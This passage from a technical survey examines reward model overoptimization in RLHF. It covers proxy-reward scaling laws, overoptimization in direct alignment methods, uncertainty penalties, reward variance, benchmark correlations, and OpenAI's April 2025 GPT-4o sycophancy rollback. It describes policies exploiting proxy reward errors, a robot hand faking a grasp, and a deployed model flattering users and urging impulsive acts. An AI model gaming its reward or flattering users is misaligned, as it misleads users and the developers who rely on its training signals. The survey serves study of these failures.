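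The two results are compatible mainly because Wu and colleagues' learner takes one response in every pair from the reference policy, whereas the outcome of the four-action example depends on a single comparison. If labelers in that example compared pairs drawn uniformly at random, half of the pairs would differ in the first feature. After 100 comparisons, the probability that most of the informative answers are misleading would be below one in a thousand, compared with 27 percent for the single comparison.

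### A reward model in place of the labelers

Simulations this small do not show whether the same failures occur in networks that learn their own features. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that most later work follows. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. The initial policy, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, and the large reward model labeled 100,000 pairs. They fitted proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the large reward model.

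The large model always chose the response it scored higher. These error-free labels don't determine a reward's scale, so Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxies after the experiments to make their scores comparable. Rescaling does not change which response a proxy ranks first, and they expect it made little difference to reinforcement learning. They also tried drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the score gap, but the results were noisier.

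The policy improved against the proxy in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning used PPO, with no KL penalty except in one set of runs. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It changes no weights, and its KL divergence from the initial policy has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this is about 5.9, and with n = 60,000 about 10.

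The proxies were trained only on comparisons between responses from the initial policy, which also generates the responses that best-of-n chooses among. They could still be badly wrong about the responses it picks. If the proxy has no ties, best-of-n makes the response at quantile u of the proxy's ranking n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the initial policy. The average square of this ratio under the initial policy is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. By the reward-shift bound from the section on KL penalties, the proxy's average error on the selected responses can be up to about √(n/2) times its root-mean-square error on the initial policy's responses, which is a factor of about 22 at n = 1,000 and 173 at n = 60,000.

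### The rise and fall of the true reward

As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the true reward, measured from a starting value of zero, with two formulas in the distance d = √KL:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

They chose both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them. The second cannot be right near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

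Measuring distance by √KL is useful because the expected score of the best of n draws is roughly proportional to it when proxy scores are normally distributed. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the expected scores for the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws are 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, each about 1.3 times √KL. If the true reward is also normal, with correlation ρ to the proxy, its expected value rises linearly with √KL, so in this idealised case α is the slope, about 1.3ρ, and β is zero. A positive β therefore measures how far the relationship between the proxy and the true reward weakens among the highest-scoring responses.

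The following table uses made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

| n | KL | d | True reward | True reward if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.16 |

The true reward peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its value there is α²/(4β). In the example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and n of about 147. (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives α/2β, the location of the peak, as the maximum score.) At twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL, the formula gives a true reward of zero, so the policy is no better than the one it started from.

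For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the true reward there is β times that distance. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d ≈ 4.1, a KL of about 16, and the reward is 1.01. The curve returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, but no formula they tried fitted these scores well.

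Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same stage in the rise or fall of the true reward. Many changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and each PPO step starts from the result of the last one, whereas best-of-n only picks among the initial policy's responses. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward.

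### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normal with mean zero. The expected true reward of a response with proxy score x̂ is then

x̂ · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a proxy score of 2.5 means an expected true reward of 2.0. The proxy overestimates every high-scoring response, but a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They associate it with the α term.

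Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence the β term, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves responses to where the proxy's learned rules no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will score very long answers highly even when the extra length adds nothing. Response C in the first section was similar, because the fitted weights greatly overvalued its length. The experiment does not establish this cause directly. They infer it because the simple noise model cannot produce a falling curve, but noise with a different distribution remains a possible explanation.

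The proxy's errors on a single prompt can be strange. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among the first 10 responses and a description of a tornado highest among the first 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

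### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

With 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A modest fall in β can have a large effect because β appears in the exponent of the distance at which the true reward peaks. In the example, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the highest true reward from 1.01 to 1.48 and moves the peak from a KL of about 16 to about 55.

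More comparisons also helped, but only above roughly 2,000. Below that number, proxies of every size predicted held-out labels hardly better than chance. Training longer on the same labels made almost no difference. The held-out loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. The concentration bounds imply that error declines gradually, without a threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold could be an artifact, because larger models did not need fewer comparisons to pass it, which contradicts other results inside OpenAI.

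"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares proxies that reached the same held-out loss with different model sizes and amounts of data. These proxies performed similarly under best-of-1,000 sampling, which is weak evidence that held-out loss predicts how well a proxy withstands optimisation. All the proxies were trained on responses from the same policy and labels from the same source, so the result may not hold for reward models whose training data come from different sources.

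In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher reward.

### What the KL penalty changed

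With a stronger KL penalty, training settled at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy, but at any given KL the true reward was about the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL, as expected from the theory, because the closed-form policy from the first section has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. It does not follow that this policy also has the highest true reward at that distance. A penalised policy that gets more proxy reward for the same KL may just be exploiting the proxy's errors more efficiently.

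This is consistent with the fast rates of Zhao and colleagues, which concern the penalised objective rather than true reward alone. The penalty also still has a use, because early stopping requires knowing when the true reward has peaked, and outside such experiments nobody sees the true reward. A penalty at least limits how far training can go, though developers still have to choose its strength.

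PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, separately from the penalty on distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues report that this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they do not know why.

Their formula also gives a prediction about collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stretches and fit a new proxy at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total true reward is k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), which equals

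d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 0.6, β = 0.25 and d = 4.1, four rounds raise the predicted reward from 1.0 to 2.4. The formula also implies that the highest achievable reward grows in proportion to k, which cannot continue forever. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stretches become too short, but they did not run the experiment.

### Direct alignment without a separate reward model

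Direct preference optimization trains no separate reward model, but it still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested three methods at seven strengths of the KL penalty. The true reward is not known in this experiment, so they instead measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

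Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a weak KL penalty, models often performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated less.

The three methods differ in how they treat the margin m, which is the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus its implied reward for the other response.

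| Method | Loss for one comparison | Margin that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | None: the loss keeps falling |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Exactly 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Anything from 1 upward |

IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC, and its largest model showed little or none. One explanation, from the paper that introduced IPO, is that DPO's loss keeps rewarding larger margins and so overrides the KL penalty. This is probably incomplete, because SLiC's loss also stops rewarding larger margins once they reach 1, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. Only IPO's loss pushes a margin back down when it grows too large.

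Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates, and its error was about half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but do not show which formula is right. Both formulas must fail at large distances, because they decrease without limit and a win rate cannot be negative.

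According to the paper, the problem arises because comparing two responses constrains only the ratio of their probabilities and leaves the probability of a third response open. To test whether training goes wrong in this way, Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree of choices with three actions at each step and trained a recurrent network on a single comparison between two paths. With all three methods, the probability of both compared paths fell, and the network moved substantial probability onto some paths outside the comparison.

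The probability of preferred responses can fall while the policy improves. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on those responses first, so the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and must become negative as the policy changes. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this divergence, the curves again rose and then fell as the divergence grew.

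Response length explained part of the change in the policies. In a regression, length predicted the implied reward better for smaller models than for larger ones, and better for all models when they stayed close to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimization, so the policies must have exploited other features too. After controlling for model size, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting preferences was only weakly related to a policy's win rate.

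### Penalising uncertainty in the last layer

If policies exploit responses about which the reward model is uncertain, one remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The ensembles described earlier do this, but every reward model in an ensemble has to score every response during training, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one. They treat the last layer's embedding as the feature map φ and measure the uncertainty of a response's reward as

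b · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(s,a) )

where M is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over all responses in the comparison data, and b is the radius of a confidence set for the last layer's weights. M⁻¹ can be computed once before policy training. With 4,096 features, each uncertainty then takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running a second reward model.

Their training method, AdvPO, looks for the policy with the best worst case over that confidence set. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. For each policy, the method takes the lowest value of ⟨θ, g⟩ over all weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ b. That minimum has a closed form, so training maximises

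⟨θ̂, g⟩ − b · ‖g‖_{M⁻¹} − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first two terms have the same form as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score, with the average features of the reference responses as the baseline v. AdvPO thus applies pessimistic maximum likelihood to a neural network by treating all layers before the last as fixed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. AdvPO penalises the average change in features, so individual changes can cancel. Suppose half of a policy's responses differ from the reference average by a vector z and the other half by −z. Penalising each response's distance from the reference average gives every response a penalty of b · ‖z‖_{M⁻¹}, but AdvPO's penalty is zero. This is reasonable for a linear reward, since any error in the weights overestimates one half by as much as it underestimates the other, and the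 estimate of the policy's average value is correct.

The guarantee behind the uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide network, and its bound contains an unspecified constant. Another weakness is that M is built from the features of individual responses, while comparisons provide information only about the effect of feature differences. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, M reflects plenty of data about politeness, but the comparisons don't show how much politeness affects the reward.

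In the running example, labelers compare only A with B, and λ = 0.1. The table shows how large the effect can be on the uncertainty about the gap between C and A, leaving out the radius.

| Comparisons of A with B | From feature differences | From individual responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.29 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.28 | 0.03 |

When the covariance is computed from individual responses, the uncertainty about C seems to vanish, even though no comparison has tested the direction in which C is overrated. For the confidence set to contain the true weights, b would have to grow in proportion to √n. The mismatch is smaller when the two responses in a pair have little in common, because the covariance of their difference is then close to the sum of their separate covariances.

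In a synthetic test with known true rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that the estimated uncertainty tracked the gap between true and proxy reward and signalled overoptimization. This is encouraging because the theorem's assumptions are strong. They also report that AdvPO beat ordinary PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Those comparisons used human-assisted evaluation rather than a known reward, so they test whether the policies are better but not whether the uncertainty estimate is the reason.

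### When the true reward is another model

Treating a reward model as the true reward makes it possible to score millions of responses, but that model has its own faults. For the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses was an explanation of potholes. The large reward model gave it 0.55 and gave the usual answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the pothole explanation was better than the correct answer by the experiment's measure.

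The proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment also had the same architecture as the model that labeled the data, and all of them started from pretrained GPT-3 models. The proxies and the labeling model may therefore share mistakes that people would not make. A proxy probably imitates a related model more easily than it imitates people. If so, the experiment understates how soon overoptimization begins with human labels. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer.

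The labels were also unusually good. An error-free choice between two responses can carry one bit of information. A labeler who picks the better response 84 percent of the time, the rate inferred earlier from how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed, provides at most 0.37 bits. By that measure, the 90,000 training labels were equivalent to at least 240,000 human labels. All of them came from one source with one set of preferences, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the disagreement among human annotators about what makes a response good.

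The policies were weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

Finally, human labels may not reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. In their experiment, the labels match the true reward by definition, so this failure cannot occur.

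## Measurements on real reward models and deployed systems

Developers cannot calculate the weight error of a real reward model, so they usually measure its held-out pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labelled pairs kept out of training in which the model scores the preferred response higher. This accuracy is a fairly good predictor of how well the model will pick the best of several finished responses, but a much poorer predictor of how good a policy will be after training on that reward.

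### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Suppose a prompt has 40 possible responses, and a reward model ranks 39 of them correctly but puts the worst one first. The model misorders only the 39 pairs that include the worst response, out of 780 pairs in total, so its pairwise accuracy is 95 percent. A greedy policy trained on this reward would still produce the worst response every time. With 1,000 responses, the same mistake would leave accuracy at 99.8 percent.

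Accuracy counts all pairs equally, but training favors the responses ranked highest. Larger groups of responses are a stricter test. If the model had to pick the best of four random responses, it would fail whenever the worst was among them, and its accuracy would drop to 90 percent. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of how researchers test reward models, cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations predict a trained policy's performance better than averages do.

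A reward model's accuracy also depends on where the responses come from. Benchmarks typically pair responses from a range of other models, whereas training applies the reward to the policy's own responses. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps between responses, which affects how far and how fast the policy changes.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of gap size. Its central quantity is the reward variance, Var[r̂(s,a)], over responses a that the starting policy gives to a prompt s. This is the variance of the proxy reward itself, whereas the variance of the proxy's error determined the penalised loss earlier.

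The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response, where the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The slope of the expected proxy reward with respect to the logit of response a is

π(a|s) · (r̂(s,a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average proxy reward on that prompt. Squaring these slopes and adding them up gives at most the reward variance, because π(a|s)² is never larger than π(a|s). The gradient is therefore no longer than the standard deviation of the reward. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the objective is nearly flat. The KL penalty adds nothing at the start of training, since its own slope is zero at the reference policy.

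A flat objective could in principle steepen as soon as training begins. Razin and colleagues rule this out for any language model that generates text token by token in the usual way. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the minimum time ten times longer. The omitted factor depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, response length and the network.

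Two more theorems cover policies with one logit per response. For any starting policy, the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly under a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly under one that misranks almost every pair of responses. The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but gives the likely ones almost identical scores. The inaccurate model scores a single good response far above the rest, so training moves probability to that response in time on the order of one over its starting probability, and the ranking of the others hardly matters.

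The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model singles out good response X and another singles out good response Y. A policy that sometimes produces X but almost never Y learns quickly from the first and slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces Y but almost never X. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering the policy therefore can't be right for both policies.

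When the variance is low, the proxy reward barely rises, and developers can see this slow learning in the training curve. In overoptimization, the model learns the wrong thing while the proxy reward keeps rising, so the curve appears to show successful training.

Low reward variance would limit the gains from even perfect optimisation, not just from gradient methods. Under the closed-form policy from the first section, the expected proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's by about η times the reward variance when η is small. Scaling up all rewards by a constant factor raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that such scaling did not change their results. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is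 always optimal for it.

### Testing the effect of reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons were between responses from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest came from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the differences between its scores. All the rewards were on a common scale.

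| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Fitted, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Fitted, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
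| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model, whose reward differences had been shrunk, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one fitted proxy beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. The more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

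After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy correlated with it at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and at −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The reported rank correlations are possible only if they cover six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. They were also measured after one of six training passes, which favours whatever makes training fast. Among the five fitted models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the models identically, so we cannot tell from those five which of the two matters. The sixth model shows that accuracy alone is not enough.

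In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest variance for every policy. The high variance sped up learning, and RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in true reward.

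### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies, and how well accuracy predicted performance depended on how researchers measured it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative data since then. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

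Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got too many right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower when a strong model writes the answers.

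They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, very poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |
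| Built from Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. One that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but this depends on the three very poor reward models. Without them, the correlation is −0.72. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results is still 0.65. The benchmark can therefore identify a very poor reward model before PPO but gives little help in choosing among decent ones.

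Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that its training prompts should match those used in PPO. They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself. The gap between reward models from the policy's lineage and those from the other lineage persisted when they weakened the KL penalty. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but did not show that this causes the gap. Only three of the 17 reward models came from the other lineage. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint over several settings. This hides any later fall in performance, so similar results for nine reward models do not show that they resist overoptimization equally well.

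Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, and later studies also report that older benchmarks poorly predict how well trained policies perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than a tenth of the variation in the policies' performance, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Scores on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60 percent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims a much higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks.

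*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose during training when either model was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, but the policy's test scores kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

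Lai and colleagues' proposed explanation is that RRM-32B often made the right choice for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasoning with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the reasoning failed this check in 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. Across their reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated with policy performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of choices with both the right answer and sound reasoning correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

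That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the six other reward models for which Lai and colleagues list policy scores, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure, a much smaller gap. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference explanations, so the stricter measure partly reflects agreement with one model. Even so, accuracy did not predict the collapse, which is the outcome developers most need to anticipate.

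In all three later papers, the best predictor is the measure the paper introduces. Researchers with no stake in a measure would need to repeat the comparison on new policies before developers could rely on the measure.

### Comparisons of the policy's own responses

One theoretical explanation for why benchmark accuracy transfers poorly is inadequate coverage. With a KL penalty, the proofs of Wu and colleagues require the comparisons to cover the reference policy, and excellent responses from another model may not cover it.

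*Chasing the Tail* (2025) includes a direct test on health questions. It fitted one reward model to pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy's own base model, and another to pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled all the pairs and judged the trained policies' win rates. HealthBench is a separate medical test.

| Source of compared responses | Win rate | HealthBench score |
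|---|---|---|
| Policy's base model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Comparing only the better responses led to a worse policy. This fits the theory, since the policy initially has to choose among its own mediocre responses, and comparing two excellent responses may give little information about mediocre ones. Adding Gemini's pairs to the policy's own improved the win rate but not the HealthBench score. The paper infers that the extra pairs trained the reward model on superficial features that the judge favors.

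The five reward models fitted by Razin and colleagues show the same trade-off. The one trained only on UltraFeedback comparisons was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Neither experiment measured the coverage factor, but both suggest that developers should at least test accuracy on responses from the policy they plan to train.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

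Deployed systems rarely provide evidence of this kind, because companies seldom describe their reward signals. An exception is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

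OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

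OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch generally looked good, and in an A/B test, a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

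A shift in weights can cause this kind of failure even if every signal is estimated perfectly. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the candid answer wins 0.80 to 0.65. With three quarters of the weight on approval, the flattering answer wins 0.78 to 0.70. More ratings would make the approval scores more precise but not change the result.

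The case shows that a reward can pass a major developer's ordinary tests and still produce behaviour the developer does not want, but it does not show why. The fitted signal may have overestimated how much users would like flattering answers, which would be estimation error. Or it may have predicted their ratings correctly, in which case the ratings were the wrong target. Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction.

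The A/B test favours the second explanation, because users who tried the model should have been disappointed if the signal had badly overestimated their approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the rollback, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But OpenAI published no figures from the test, no comparison of predicted with actual ratings, and no results from retraining the model with only the new signal removed. Either the comparison or the retraining would help separate the causes.

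### What nobody has reported

No developer appears to have published any of the theory's main quantities for a production reward model, though some would be easy to calculate.

Developers cannot measure weight error directly, but they could refit the last layer on fresh labels and report how much the weights change. This would estimate the error due to limited data, but it would miss any error that both fits share, including error from fitting the wrong target.

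Measuring coverage requires only the features of the compared responses and of the trained policy's responses, plus a baseline. It doesn't require the true reward or new labels. Zhang and colleagues computed a related measure of uncertainty, but only for research models. For deployed models, the closest published evidence is still accuracy on held-out pairs, such as that reported for InstructGPT.

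Developers could approximate curvature, the slope of the logistic function at the reward gaps between compared responses, from scores they already have. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of these gaps for InstructGPT, so the slope inferred earlier relies on the assumption that every pair had the same gap.

Misspecification is the hardest of these to measure. Developers would need repeated labels on the trained policy's own responses, and even then the labels would record only what people choose. The GPT-4o update suggests that what people choose can differ from what the developer wants.
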